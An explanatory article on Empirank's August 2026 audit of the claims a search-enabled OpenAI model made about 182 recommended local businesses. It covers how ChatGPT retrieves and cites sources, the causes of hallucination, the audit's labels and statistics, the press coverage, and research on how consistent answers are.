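# False claims about businesses in OpenAI's recommendations: the Empirank audit of August 2026

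## How an AI assistant comes to recommend a business

In August 2026 the research firm Empirank published an audit of claims a search-enabled OpenAI model made about 182 local businesses it recommended. Empirank tested 1,257 claims, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. The evidence contradicted 24 of them, involving 20 of the businesses, and did not settle another 479.

A search-enabled model is a language model that can look up web pages before it answers. The best-known assistant of this kind is ChatGPT, which had 1.2 billion weekly users in November 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Businesses in ChatGPT*. A claim is one statement of fact about a business that evidence could confirm or contradict, such as its address, Sunday hours or trade licence.

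### From a question to a few names

Take someone who asks ChatGPT for a good plumber in Leeds. There may be no search at all. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, a help page, ChatGPT may search by itself when a question would benefit from current information; otherwise the model answers from what it absorbed in training. Fea, in *Does ChatGPT recommend businesses like yours?*, maintains that ChatGPT no longer answers local questions from training data, since everyone has had web search since February 2025. That looks too strong. Nectiv analysed more than 8,500 ChatGPT prompts in 2025 and saw a search on only 59 percent of those with a local intent, according to Herdl. (The share may well be higher by now.)

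When ChatGPT does search, it first rewrites the question. In OpenAI's example, a user in the San Francisco area asks for good restaurants "near me", and ChatGPT turns this into the query "top restaurants San Francisco". It estimates the user's location from the IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, unless the user has chosen to share the device's location. ChatGPT can also draw on saved memories, so it may search for vegan restaurants if the user once mentioned being vegan. The plumber question includes the city, so ChatGPT has little left to guess about location.

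ChatGPT then sends the query to one or more outside search companies, reads the results, and may send narrower queries. It may also pass the user's location to companies that supply business listings, so an answer can draw on both web pages and database records.

The step OpenAI explains least is how the model picks three or four plumbers from this material. The company ranks search results by "multiple factors" and guarantees nobody a place. In a test of 1,000 product prompts reported by Search Engine Land, answers named an average of 5.2 products with search on and 6.2 with it off. Vladimir Pitenin of Norly Research compared AI recommendations with a full census of restaurants, cafes and bars in Bali and found that at least 85.6 percent of the venues did not appear in any run, according to PPC Land. An audit of recommended businesses, like Empirank's, therefore covers a small part of the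 market, and probably the better-documented part.

Last, the model writes one or more sentences about each business and attaches citations, which are links to the pages it offers as sources. A cited page may not support the answer. OpenAI leaves it to the reader to open the page and check, and warns that results and citations can be "incomplete, outdated, or incorrect".

Researchers often send their questions through OpenAI's programming interface, which other companies' software uses to reach the models, instead of through the app. The steps are much the same, but the developer makes choices that the app makes for its users. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Web search*, a developer can supply a city and country, force a search or leave it optional, limit the search to as many as 100 websites, and restrict the model to stored copies of pages. The guide also distinguishes citations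 from sources, which are all the web addresses the model consulted and often outnumber the citations.

The kind of model also affects how an assistant searches and which sources it uses. According to an earlier version of OpenAI's guide, a simple model passes the user's query to the search tool and works from the top results, while a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers, manages the search itself. Writesonic, a software vendor, compared two ChatGPT models on the same prompts and found that they shared only 7 percent of their cited sources, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT's Default & Premium Models Search The Web Differently*. Brands' own websites received 56 percent of the premium model's citations and 8 percent of the default model's. Rand Fishkin of the research firm SparkToro, in a study covered by Search Engine Land, raised the still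 unanswered question of whether the programming interface behaves as it does for real users. PPC Land identifies the system in the Empirank audit only as one OpenAI configuration with search, so it is hard to know how closely its answers match what a customer would read.

### Names that come before the search

Often, some of the businesses named in an assistant's answer were already in the search query, before any results came back.

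ChatGPT sends its rewritten queries to the user's browser along with the answer, and anyone can read them there with some effort. For *ChatGPT Already Knows Who It'll Recommend Before It Searches*, Mohanadasan read the queries from 60 conversations from July 2026. When asked for the best AI note-taking app, ChatGPT wrote a first query containing seven product names that the user had not typed. It added names this way in 21 of the 27 conversations in which Mohanadasan isolated the first query. ChatGPT had not yet fetched anything, so the names must have come from the model's training or from information it held about the user.

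PPC Land led its coverage with a different result from the same study, which Search Engine Journal also republished. Of 119 brands that ChatGPT named in its own queries, 68.9 percent reached the final answer, compared with 2.1 percent of the 515 brands whose pages it fetched without naming them in a query. The ratio is about 33, but a well-known product is more likely to appear in both the query and the answer, whether or not one leads to the other. The comparison also pools whole conversations, so a brand that ChatGPT came across in one exchange and searched for in the next counts as one it knew beforehand. For this reason, Mohanadasan considers the 21 of 27 figure cleaner. After further tests, he revised the article's title because ChatGPT also recommends brands that never appear in its queries.

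All of this comes from one account in Dubai, mostly from questions about software. Mohanadasan also sells search marketing services and a keyword tool, and discloses this. Genezio, another vendor, collected a much larger sample of 220,000 ChatGPT queries and reports that only 11.9 percent contained a brand the user had not mentioned. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Mohanadasan looked only at the first query of each conversation and chose questions that ask for a recommendation, but the gap is a reason not to treat 21 in 27 as typical.

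The evidence is thinner still for plumbers. When Mohanadasan tried a local query, the script that counted brands included "Dubai" and the name of a neighbourhood. A model's training data probably contains a great deal about QuickBooks and very little about any one plumber in Leeds, so the names of small local businesses are more likely to come from the pages it retrieves. Its training data on those businesses is also likely to be patchy, so the facts it gives about them may be less reliable.

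### Where the facts come from

For each plumber on the list, the model needs a phone number, opening hours, services and perhaps a rating. This information comes from first-party sources (pages a business publishes about itself) and third-party sources (pages others publish about it, such as directories, review sites and local roundups).

The mix of sources ChatGPT uses to describe a local business depends on the trade. In December 2025 ChatGPT began to show panels of details about local businesses, and the consultancy Near Media clicked through panels in several categories. According to its *ChatGPT Local Results Now Feature a Knowledge Panel*, descriptions of law firms drew mostly on the firms' own websites. Directories and other third-party sources were more common for restaurants and home services such as plumbing.

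It is less clear where the addresses and hours in those panels come from. Near Media examined the code and concluded that OpenAI has no local business database of its own and reconciles records from several suppliers, including the map service MapQuest. But Near Media relied on ChatGPT to interpret the code, which is weak evidence about how ChatGPT works. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Gains Local Knowledge Panels* (2025) reported a suspicion that the details came directly from Google but could not confirm it.

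Yelp is one publicly known supplier of business information to OpenAI. In July 2026 it announced that it was licensing its reviews, ratings, photos and other business details for use in ChatGPT's answers, under Yelp's name and with links back to Yelp. The companies did not disclose the price, and Yelp can make similar deals with others, according to Axios' *Yelp partners with ChatGPT to surface reviews*. Axios discloses that it also has a licensing agreement with OpenAI. Empirank captured ChatGPT's answers in August, so Yelp's data may have contributed to some of them if the system Empirank tested had access to it.

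Since November 2026, after Empirank ran its audit, businesses have also been able to give OpenAI information directly. An owner proves control of the business by a call or text to its main number, or through its web domain, and can then correct its details. OpenAI's *Businesses in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT "may use this information to answer customer questions". Sterling (2026) points out in *ChatGBP, AI Sidebar, Google Says 99% Use It, Yahoo AI, the Broligarchs* that a profile does not guarantee a place in the answers.

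### Four ways a claim can be false

A false claim is one that the reviewed evidence contradicts. Sometimes the model repeats its source accurately, but the source is wrong. PPC Land reported that the software company Ahrefs invented a paperweight maker and planted conflicting stories about it online. Almost every assistant Ahrefs tested repeated made-up details from third-party pages, even though the invented maker's official FAQ denied them.

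An AI assistant can keep giving outdated details about a business for some time after the owner corrects the source. In *Inaccurate Information in Search GPT results*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user describes wrong addresses and open businesses that the search tool reported as closed. The user found and corrected the likely source pages, but the old details remained, apparently because the search tool had not fetched the pages again.

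An assistant can also confuse two businesses. Web60, a vendor that writes for small businesses, illustrates this with an assistant that merges a business with a similarly named one two counties away and gives out the other's phone number. Every detail in such an answer may come from a real page about a different business.

A model may also state a detail that no source contains, such as that a plumber has traded since 1987 when no page gives a year. This is commonly called hallucination, and researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech offered a statistical explanation for it in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate the distribution of text in a very large collection of documents. The paper argues that this produces errors even if every document is correct. It relates writing an answer to the simpler task of sorting possible answers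 into valid ones and errors. A model that wrote only valid answers could also sort them, so where sorting is hard, the model must sometimes write errors. Sorting is hardest for facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, which can't be worked out from a person's name. The share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training text roughly indicates the share that never appear, and the model can only guess at those. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once, the researchers expect a model fresh from this stage to hallucinate on at least 20 percent of birthday facts.

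Kalai and Vempala set out the core of this argument in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), but they saw no statistical reason for this first stage to cause hallucinations about facts that tend to appear more than once. They also noted that later training may reduce the other hallucinations. To explain why it has not reduced them more, the 2025 paper points to tests that give no credit for "I don't know" and so reward guessing. It proposes that each test state how confident a model should be before it answers.

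Many facts about a small plumbing business, such as its founding year and its membership of a trade body, are the same kind of fact as birthdays. The 20 percent figure is for a model that works from memory alone, so it does not directly apply to ChatGPT with search switched on, which can read the founding year on the plumber's website. But if the retrieved pages give no year and the model supplies one anyway, it is guessing in the way the paper describes.

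Empirank labels a false claim "incorrect" whatever its cause, though the remedy depends on the cause. A business can ask a directory to correct an old address, but there is no page to correct when the model has made the detail up.

### What AEO firms sell

Empirank works in answer engine optimization (AEO), a young trade that tries to get businesses named and described well in AI answers. Some practitioners call it generative engine optimization. Practitioners sell monitoring and advice on what to publish and where. Once a month, Cloutly, the company behind Fea's article, asks ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity questions such as "Who is the best plumber in this suburb?" and records whether its client appears in the answers and which rivals do. Searchable collects the claims about a client that appear in assistants' answers and lets the client's staff mark each one true or false.

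Firms measure AI answers partly because for a long time nobody else would. According to Sterling, OpenAI gave businesses no figures outside advertising until November 2026. *Businesses in ChatGPT Now Live* (Schwartz, 2026) describes the new Business Hub, which counts mentions and website clicks, but Sterling finds the data "pretty thin". A firm that wanted to know more had to question the assistants and tally the replies.

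Tallies of errors in AI answers also serve as advertising, because they give businesses a reason to pay for monitoring, which the firms that publish them often sell. That does not make their numbers wrong, but it is a reason to examine their methods closely. More than 20 vendors sell tracking tools that give conflicting results for the same brand, according to an industry framework cited by PPC Land. Optimization advice has a weaker record than monitoring. A July 2026 review of 45 studies, also described by PPC Land, found no optimization technique with a stable effect across platforms.

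Most measurements in the trade count how often an assistant names a business. Empirank instead checked whether the assistant's claims about the businesses it named were true.

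## What Empirank checked and what it found

James Tandy, Empirank's founder, wrote the audit and published it on 18 August 2026 under the internal identifier AIV-009. On 24 August he emailed it to PPC Land, whose article is the fullest press account and the basis for most of what follows. Empirank's own study may include details that the article omits.

### From 3,000 businesses to 1,257 claims

Empirank began with a pool of 3,000 businesses and kept those the model recommended in answer to local queries. It then dropped nine recommendations because it could not confidently identify the business. That left 182 businesses, about 6 percent of the pool. PPC Land does not report how many queries Empirank ran, and more queries would probably have produced recommendations for more of the 3,000.

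Starting from a pool also limits the kinds of mistake an audit can find. If the pool held only real businesses, as seems likely, Empirank would not have checked the claims about a plumber that the model had made up. The audit covers how accurately the model describes real businesses and can't show how often it invents one.

The model made 1,515 statements about the 182 businesses. Empirank set aside 258 of them as description or opinion that no evidence could settle. The other 1,257, just under seven per business, were claims it could test. Fernandez (2026), in *1 in 9 businesses OpenAI recommended carried a wrong claim*, suggests that words like "popular" and "welcoming" belong in the group set aside. Fernandez runs Relevant Audience, a marketing agency, and his article mostly retells PPC Land's.

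The percentages depend partly on how Empirank divided the model's sentences into claims, and the coverage does not include its rule for doing so. For example, if the hours were correct, "Open nine to five, Monday to Friday" could count as one confirmed claim or five.

### The labels and the results

Empirank gave each claim one label. Suppose the model describes a Leeds plumber as a friendly firm on Otley Road that opens on Saturdays, belongs to a trade association and covers the whole area. "Friendly" is an opinion, so Empirank would not test it. The address is confirmed correct if the plumber's website gives the same one, and the claim about Saturdays is incorrect if the website lists the firm as closed then. The membership is unsupported if the evidence Empirank reviewed neither confirms nor contradicts it. "Covers the whole area" may be too vague to judge, which would make it ambiguous.

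The 1,257 claims came out like this:

| Label | Meaning | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed correct | The evidence directly supported the claim | 749 | 59.6% |
| Unsupported | The evidence neither confirmed nor contradicted it | 479 | 38.1% |
| Incorrect | The evidence contradicted it | 24 | 1.9% |
| Ambiguous | The wording or the evidence did not allow a reliable decision | 5 | 0.4% |
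| Outdated | No definition in the coverage | 0 | 0% |

The 24 false claims concerned 20 businesses, or 11.0 percent of the 182. Five businesses had at least one error that Empirank rated as high severity. The coverage does not explain the rating. In his advice to businesses, Tandy says errors about location, availability, credentials, services and branches are the most likely to change what a customer does, so the rating may use similar criteria.

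The evidence settled 773 claims, and 96.9 percent of those were correct. Tandy finds this reassuring but does not present it as the overall result, because it leaves out the 479 claims the evidence could not settle.

These numbers depend on what evidence Empirank reviewed, which the coverage barely describes. Empirank must have looked beyond the pages the model cited, because it also confirmed about half of the claims in recommendations that had no citation. It is unclear whether it checked official registers or phoned anyone. "Confirmed correct" therefore means that a claim matched something Empirank looked at. If a plumber's website still shows last year's opening hours and the model repeats them, an auditor who relies on the website will confirm them.

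Empirank labelled no claims outdated, which is odd given that people complain about AI search tools repeating old details. The model's information may have been current, or Empirank may have been unable to tell which claims were outdated. To label a claim outdated, a checker needs evidence that it used to be true, and a live web page seldom shows its earlier versions. Some of the 24 incorrect claims could therefore have once been true.

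### Names and credentials

PPC Land gives results for only two kinds of claim. Empirank confirmed 181 of 182 identity claims (99.5 percent) and 5 of 26 accreditation claims (19.2 percent).

The 99.5 percent rate is partly due to Empirank removing the nine recommendations with unclear identities before it judged any claims. Those were the most likely to contain identity errors. When an assistant blends two similarly named plumbers, for instance, the result is hard to match to either firm. Dropping such cases was reasonable, because nobody can check the phone number of a business they can't identify. If Empirank had kept all nine and confirmed none of their identities, the rate would have been 181 of 191, or about 95 percent. If each of the nine had also had a false claim, the business-level rate of false claims would have risen from 11 to about 15 percent.

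It is also unclear what counts as an identity claim. There are exactly as many as there are businesses, which suggests one per business, perhaps just its name. If so, the 99.5 percent figure doesn't show that the model gets addresses and phone numbers right.

Identity claims raise the overall result considerably. Without them, Empirank confirmed 568 of 1,075 claims, or about 53 percent instead of 59.6.

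The low figure for accreditations came mostly from missing evidence, as Tandy says. Empirank seldom found that a business lacked the credential; usually it found nothing either way. PPC Land points out that proof of trade licences, professional memberships and awards is usually found in membership registries or association directories, if it is public at all. Anyone can search some of these registries, such as Britain's Gas Safe Register of gas engineers. If Empirank did not search such registers, doing so might settle some of the 21 accreditation claims it left unconfirmed.

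The accreditation figure is striking, but it accounts for very little of the total. Even if all 21 accreditation claims were unsupported, at least 458 of the 479 unsupported claims were about something else. Claims about neither identity nor accreditation number 1,049, five-sixths of the whole, and Empirank confirmed about 54 percent of them. They presumably include opening hours, phone numbers and services, the details a customer is most likely to act on. The coverage does not break them down further, so readers can't tell whether the model is more reliable on some of these details than on others.

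### Citations and sources

Empirank also tested whether citations were a sign of accuracy. In recommendations with at least one citation, it confirmed 59.9 percent of 1,199 claims, covering 170 businesses. In recommendations without citations, it confirmed 31 of 58 claims (53.4 percent), covering 12 businesses, and confirming four more would have closed the gap. Tandy presents the gap as describing this sample, not as an effect of citations, partly because 12 businesses are too few for a reliable comparison.

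The two groups also contain different mixes of claims. Recommendations without citations had about five claims each, compared with seven for those with citations, so identity claims, which are easy to confirm, made up a larger share of their total. Assuming one identity claim per business, excluding these claims lowers the confirmed share to about 53 percent for recommendations with citations and 41 to 44 percent for those without. This gap is wider than the published one but no more reliable, because only 46 claims remain in the group without citations.

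Empirank could not confirm about 481 of the claims in the cited recommendations. Since the whole audit found only 24 incorrect and five ambiguous claims, at least 452 of the 481 must have been unsupported. The model regularly attached links to recommendations containing claims that Empirank could not confirm from any evidence it had.

Part of the explanation is that Empirank recorded citations for each recommendation as a whole. One link puts every claim about a plumber in the cited group, even if the linked page gives only the address. The model may have taken the other details from a page it read but did not cite, which OpenAI's developer guide allows for. It may also have drawn them from its training data, or guessed. The published split can't separate these possibilities, which matter to anyone deciding how far to trust a linked answer.

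Empirank confirmed 75.2 percent of the 105 claims that had only first-party sources and 57.5 percent of the 1,064 that had only third-party sources. A "source" here is probably a page cited with the recommendation. It can't be a page that backed the claim, because Empirank would then have confirmed every claim. The two groups total 1,169 claims, 30 fewer than the 1,199 in the cited group. The other 30 presumably had both kinds of source, and by subtraction Empirank confirmed 27 of them. The coverage does not mention this group, and its 30 claims may come from only a few businesses.

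Tandy notes that the two groups differ in size and content, and does not conclude from the 75.2 percent figure that a business's own pages produce more accurate answers. A firm in the AEO trade could easily have used the figure to sell businesses on publishing more on their own websites, and PPC Land credits Empirank for not doing so. At seven claims per business, 105 claims could come from as few as 15 businesses, some of which may have had unusually thorough websites.

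The comparison may also be partly circular. If the model copies a plumber's services from the plumber's website and the auditor checks them against the same website, they will match. The match shows that the model copied accurately, but not that the plumber offers those services, and businesses have obvious reasons to exaggerate. Directory pages are often shorter, so an auditor who starts from one will find fewer of the details the model mentioned, whether or not they are true.

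All of these comparisons use the share of claims that Empirank confirmed, and a low share mostly reflects many unsupported claims. The coverage does not split the 24 false claims by citation or source, so recommendations with citations may have had proportionally more or fewer false claims.

### Why unsupported claims stay separate

If Empirank had added the 479 unsupported claims to the 24 incorrect ones, it could have announced an inaccuracy rate of 40 percent. Tandy argues that this would overstate the model's errors. He also thinks the distinction matters in practice, because a business needs a correction if a claim about it is false, but better public evidence about itself if the claim is unsupported. He wrote in his email to PPC Land that "unsupported does not mean false", and described the 479 claims as a limit of the research, not an accusation against the model.

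This is a sound decision, and a less careful firm might have published the bigger number. But an unsupported claim may still be false. If the model invents a founding year for a plumber and no page gives the real one, Empirank has to call the claim unsupported because nothing contradicts it. The less there is online about a business, the more likely a made-up detail is to get this label. The "incorrect" label works best for clearly published facts, such as opening hours, which a model with search also has the best chance of getting right.

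So 24 is best read as a minimum. If Empirank applied every label correctly, the number of false claims is between 24 and 508 (1.9 to 40.4 percent). The upper figure counts every incorrect, unsupported and ambiguous claim as false, which is not believable because many true facts about small businesses never appear online.

The audit can't establish how many of the unsupported claims are false. Someone would have to ask the businesses to find out. If unsupported claims were false as often as the settled ones, which were false 24 times in 773, they would add about 15 false claims to the 24. But that assumption is weak, because the unsupported group probably contains more than its share of guesses. A claim that the model guessed is likely to be harder to confirm than one it read on a public page.

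### What the audit leaves open

Empirank collected the model's answers from a single OpenAI configuration in August 2026 and analyzed that fixed set. Tandy warns that another model, interface or month might give different results. In support, PPC Land cites the search-data company SISTRIX, which found that ChatGPT changed 74 percent of its citations per week. A repeat of the audit a month later could therefore have drawn on largely different pages, though the facts in the answers would not necessarily change as quickly, since two directories can list the same phone number.

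Tandy also notes that the results apply to the 182 businesses the model recommended, not to the pool of 3,000. Claims about the other businesses would be harder to confirm, since those businesses are probably less well documented. AI agents, rather than human reviewers, did the quality control.

The coverage omits several details that readers need to apply the results elsewhere. It does not name the model, so it is unclear whether the 24 errors came from OpenAI's best system or a cheap one. Fernandez notes that it also omits the markets and languages. A dentist in a city where every practice has a detailed website is much easier to describe accurately than a mechanic whose only page is on a social network.

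The coverage also doesn't give the wording of the queries, which could affect the mix of claims. A request for "a good electrician" might return ratings and opening hours, while a request for "a licensed electrician" will return more claims about licences, which Empirank found the hardest to confirm. Different queries might therefore have noticeably changed the share of the same model's claims that Empirank confirmed.

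The coverage gives no example of a false claim, which is its most serious gap. Readers can't tell whether a typical one was a slightly wrong closing time or another firm's phone number. They also can't tell how many of the 24 came from a wrong source page, a mix-up between two businesses or an invention by the model. Even a list of the five high-severity cases would make the audit much easier to judge.

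### How the press retold it

Sostav, a Russian news site for the advertising trade, covered the audit the day after PPC Land's article. Its headline, *В рекомендациях OpenAI нашли недостоверную информацию о каждой девятой компании* (2026), means roughly that OpenAI's recommendations contained unreliable information about one in nine companies. Sostav links to Empirank's study, but its passage on the kinds of claim follows PPC Land's so closely that it looks like a translation.

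Where PPC Land wrote that the "reviewed evidence" contradicted a claim, Sostav's Russian version uses *проверенные данные*, which a Russian reader will normally take to mean "verified data". The evidence Empirank reviewed included directory pages that may themselves be wrong, so the Russian wording makes the 24 false claims sound more certain than they are.

The accreditation result fared worse. Sostav turned accreditation claims into claims about "information about companies", a description that fits every claim in the audit. Its subtitle then tells readers that most of the errors are in information about companies. Empirank found no such thing: the accreditation claims had the lowest confirmed share, and mostly for lack of evidence. The article itself mentions the missing evidence further down, so it contradicts its own subtitle. (Identity claims suffered as well. In the Russian text they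 concern the identification of a person.)

Fernandez is more accurate, but he overstates what "unsupported" means. He describes an unsupported claim as one that no accessible source confirms or denies. Empirank established only that the evidence it reviewed did neither, and a business may well have published the fact on a page it never opened. Fernandez adds that businesses are responsible for the missing evidence at least as often as the model is. The audit contains no data on that, and the view suits his interests because he heads a marketing agency, and agencies help businesses publish more about themselves.

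PPC Land overreaches when it compares the audit with other research. It says other work on AI accuracy shows the same arithmetic, in which a tolerable average hides a larger risk to each business. It cites a survey by the marketing agency NP Digital, in which 47.1 percent of marketers reported meeting AI inaccuracies several times a week, and a test by the entertainment-data company Gracenote, in which AI systems invented about a fifth of their answers about streaming titles when they had no reliable data. As PPC Land reports them, the first figure is a share of people and the second a share of answers, and neither study compares a rate per claim with a rate per business, as Empirank did.

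None of the three articles includes a response from OpenAI. All three repeat Empirank's figures, and none of their writers reports having rechecked a claim, so the articles do not independently confirm the audit. Fernandez warns his clients that nobody should present the results as an error rate for Thailand, where many businesses split their details between a website, a Facebook page and a messaging account. He also warns them that 11.0 percent is the share of audited businesses with at least one false claim, not the share of answers that are wrong.

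## From 1.9 percent of claims to 11 percent of businesses

Empirank's two main rates, 1.9 percent of claims and 11.0 percent of businesses, come from the same 24 false claims. According to PPC Land, Tandy builds the study's argument around this difference because an agency is responsible for named clients, and even one false claim about a client is a problem for that client, even if the average is good.

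Both rates are right. They answer different questions, and a short formula connects them.

### The formula

Suppose every claim has the same chance, p, of being false, and that errors are independent, so one false claim about a business makes another no more likely. The chance that a given claim is not false is 1 − p. For a business with n claims, the chance that none of them is false is (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one false claim is

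1 − (1 − p)^n

In the audit, p is 1.9 percent and n averages 6.9. The formula gives 12.5 percent, or about 23 of the 182 businesses, and Empirank found 20.

A business-level rate therefore depends heavily on how much the model writes. At the same accuracy per claim, three claims per business would give a rate of 5.6 percent and twenty would give 32 percent. An assistant that writes one line about each plumber will look safer than one that writes a paragraph, even if its claims are false just as often. It makes little sense to compare the business-level rates of two audits without knowing how many claims each one tested per business.

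The audit found slightly fewer affected businesses than the formula predicts, mainly because some businesses had more than one error. Four of the 24 errors fell on a business that already had one, compared with the one or two expected if errors landed at random. Errors could cluster this way if, for example, a model confused two plumbers and got both the address and the phone number wrong. But chance alone would produce four or more such repeats about one time in 25, so the evidence for clustering is only moderate.

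Unequal numbers of claims also lower the expected rate, because each extra claim adds less risk to a business that already has many. The effect is small. If half the businesses had two claims and half had twelve, the expected rate would be 12.2 percent, compared with 12.6 percent if all had seven.

### Other denominators

The 1.9 percent rate is 24 false claims out of all 1,257. Leaving out the claims that the evidence could not settle gives 24 of 773, or 3.1 percent, which is a better measure of how often a claim was false when the evidence could settle it.

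The overall rate depends on how many of the 479 unsupported claims are false. Each additional 10 percent that are false adds 3.8 percentage points to the claim-level rate. The table shows several possible shares and the business-level rate the formula gives for each.

| Share of unsupported claims that are false | False claims in total | Claim-level rate | Business-level rate by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
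| None | 24 | 1.9% | 12.5% |
| 3.1%, as among settled claims | 39 | 3.1% | 19% |
| 10% | 72 | 5.7% | 33% |
| 25% | 144 | 11.4% | 57% |
| All | 503 | 40.0% | 97% |

The last row is not believable, but the published counts don't rule out any row. They are equally consistent with every split of the 479 claims into true and false, so preferring a low figure requires outside knowledge.

The business-level rate is more sensitive to this uncertainty than the claim-level rate. If only one in ten unsupported claims were false, about a third of the businesses would have at least one false claim, three times the published 11 percent.

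A larger audit of the same kind would not narrow the range, because the number of unsupported claims would grow along with the rest. Asking the businesses would narrow it quickly. If someone checked 100 randomly chosen unsupported claims by phone and found ten false, the share of all claims that are false would probably lie between 4.0 and 8.5 percent, instead of between 1.9 and 40 percent.

### Sampling error

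Even if every label were correct, a different sample of 182 businesses would have produced somewhat different numbers. A 95 percent interval expresses this uncertainty. If someone repeated the sampling many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true rate.

The Wilson interval, a standard way to estimate the uncertainty in a proportion, is about 7 to 16 percent for the business-level rate, so the true rate could easily be one in fourteen or one in six rather than one in nine. Five businesses, 2.7 percent of the total, had a high-severity error, and the interval for that rate is 1.2 to 6.3 percent.

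The same method gives an interval of 1.3 to 2.8 percent for the claim-level rate if the 1,257 claims are independent. They are not quite independent, because each business has about seven claims and errors may cluster within a business. But based on the published counts, at least 16 of the 20 affected businesses had exactly one false claim. Even if one business had five false claims and the other 19 had one each, the interval would widen only to about 1.1 to 3.2 percent.

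These intervals account only for sampling error, not for wrong labels or false claims among the 479. Any false claims among the 479 could easily matter more than sampling error.

### Do citations or sources make a difference?

The share of claims Empirank confirmed was 6.5 percentage points higher in recommendations with citations than in those without. If the true shares were equal, samples of this size would still differ by at least that much about a third of the time. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from 7 points lower with citations to 20 points higher, and grouping the claims by business would widen it.

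Empirank had 58 claims without citations and would have needed about 760 to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real gap of this size. Testing whether citations go with fewer false claims would be harder still, because at the overall rate, 58 claims would include about one false claim.

The gap between claims with only first-party sources and those with only third-party sources is larger, at almost 18 points. If the claims were independent, a gap this wide would arise by chance less than once in 2,000 samples.

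But they may be far from independent, because the 105 first-party claims could come from as few as 15 businesses. If the claims about each business were either all true or all false, the 105 claims would amount to only about 15 observations, and chance could easily explain the gap. The actual case is somewhere between that and full independence.

Even if the gap is real, the sources may not be the cause. Near Media found that ChatGPT relies more on first-party pages for law firms than for restaurants or home services. The first-party group may therefore contain more law firms, whose details may be easier to confirm. A fairer test would compare the same kind of claim, such as opening hours, for businesses in the same trade.

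### What the rate means for a customer

Suppose someone in Leeds asks for a plumber and gets five names. If there is an 11.0 percent chance of a false claim about each one, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false claim is 1 − 0.89^5, or 44 percent. Because the 11.0 percent figure is subject to sampling error, the chance could be from 31 to 59 percent. The chance of at least one high-severity error is about 13 percent.

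Longer lists are more likely to contain a false claim. Yext, which sells services for managing business listings, found in *Four AIs, one question, four different answers* (2026) that four assistants named about seven businesses on average when asked for ten. With seven names, the chance of at least one false claim is 56 percent.

If the model took all five plumbers from one outdated directory, errors about them would tend to occur together, so the false claims would be concentrated in fewer shortlists. A customer who looks at only one plumber on the list faces an 11 percent risk of a false claim, which may concern something the customer doesn't care about.

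### Which businesses the sample represents

The calculation for the customer assumes that the 182 businesses are typical of those an assistant recommends. They are not typical of all local businesses. *Invisible to the Machine* (Pitenin, 2026) used the Bali census to compare recommended venues with the rest. Venues with their own website had nearly twice the odds of being recommended. More reviews, listed prices and mentions elsewhere on the web were also associated with better odds, but a higher star rating was not. Norly Research, which funded the work, discloses a commercial interest.

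If assistants have less information about obscure businesses, they may make false claims about more than 11 percent of them when customers ask about them by name.

The business-level rate counts each business in the sample once, however often the model recommends it. If the businesses customers see most often are better documented and so have fewer false claims made about them, the 11 percent rate overstates how often customers see false claims. The coverage of the audit includes no figures to check this.

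### The same question, asked again

Several studies from 2026 show how much a fixed set of answers, like the one Empirank analyzed, can change when someone repeats the questions.

Fishkin and Patrick O'Donnell of Gumshoe.ai, an AI tracking startup, had volunteers run 12 prompts asking for recommendations, from chef's knives to cancer hospitals, 60 to 100 times on each platform. According to Search Engine Journal, the chance that ChatGPT or Google's AI search would return the same list of brands twice was below 1 in 100. Detailed's *AI Search Response Consistency* gives a calmer picture. Five questions, each put to ChatGPT more than 100 times, brought back exactly the same brands in 23 percent of responses. (Detailed belongs to Ahrefs, which sells search marketing software.)

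The choice of questions probably explains much of this disagreement. For *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) ran 200 prompts 50 times each on ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity for each of two countries, collecting 60,000 responses within four days in July. Differences between prompts accounted for about two thirds of the variation in stability. Prompts with objective answers gave much steadier lists than subjective ones, and "a good plumber" is a subjective request. Two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt named a different first item 28 percent of the time, and on average 63 percent of all the items named in the two answers appeared in both.

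Some of the variation begins with the search query. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) reports that on three assistants, answers based on more similar queries had more similar sources and mentioned more similar brands. But ChatGPT's lists still differed when the query and the cited sites were the same. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues scored the similarity of these lists from 0 to 1, giving most weight to the top places, and the average was 0.82.

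None of this work measured whether the answers were true, and Busch-Geertsema and colleagues point out that a stable answer can be wrong. A new run of Empirank's queries would probably replace many of the 182 businesses. If the replacements were equally well documented, the overall rate should stay fairly close to 11 percent, apart from sampling error.

The result for any one business is much less reliable. The next answer may omit a false claim about a plumber's Sunday hours and include a different false claim. The share of businesses with at least one false claim therefore grows as more customers ask. If ten answers about a business each contained seven new, independent claims, the chance of at least one false claim would be about 74 percent. If all ten repeated the same seven claims, the chance would stay at about 12.5 percent. Real answers presumably fall between these two cases, which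 would put the share above 11 percent over a month of ordinary use.

### Weeks or luck?

The 74 percent weekly change in ChatGPT's sources, given in section two, applies only to Germany. The original study, SISTRIX's *AI Citation drift*, gives 60 percent for the UK and 42 percent for France. These percentages are the share of websites cited in one week that ChatGPT had not cited for the same prompt the week before. ChatGPT cited only three or four websites per answer, so replacing one or two changes the figure a lot. SISTRIX, which sells a tool for tracking AI answers, followed 82,619 prompts on ChatGPT and two Google products for 17 weeks, ending in April 2026. The ChatGPT data include only prompts with consistent source attribution.

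Turnover like this may not mean that an audit soon goes out of date. SISTRIX compared weekly snapshots and reports no repeat runs on the same day, so its figures can't separate changes over time from ordinary variation between runs.

In *Don't Measure Once*, Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026) of the University of St. Gallen separated day-to-day changes from variation between repeated runs. They put Swiss consumer questions to four AI search services daily for about six weeks, then repeated the questions up to ten times in quick succession. Answers from one day to the next shared 34 to 42 percent of their sources, depending on the topic, which was almost the same as the 32 to 43 percent shared by answers within 24 hours.

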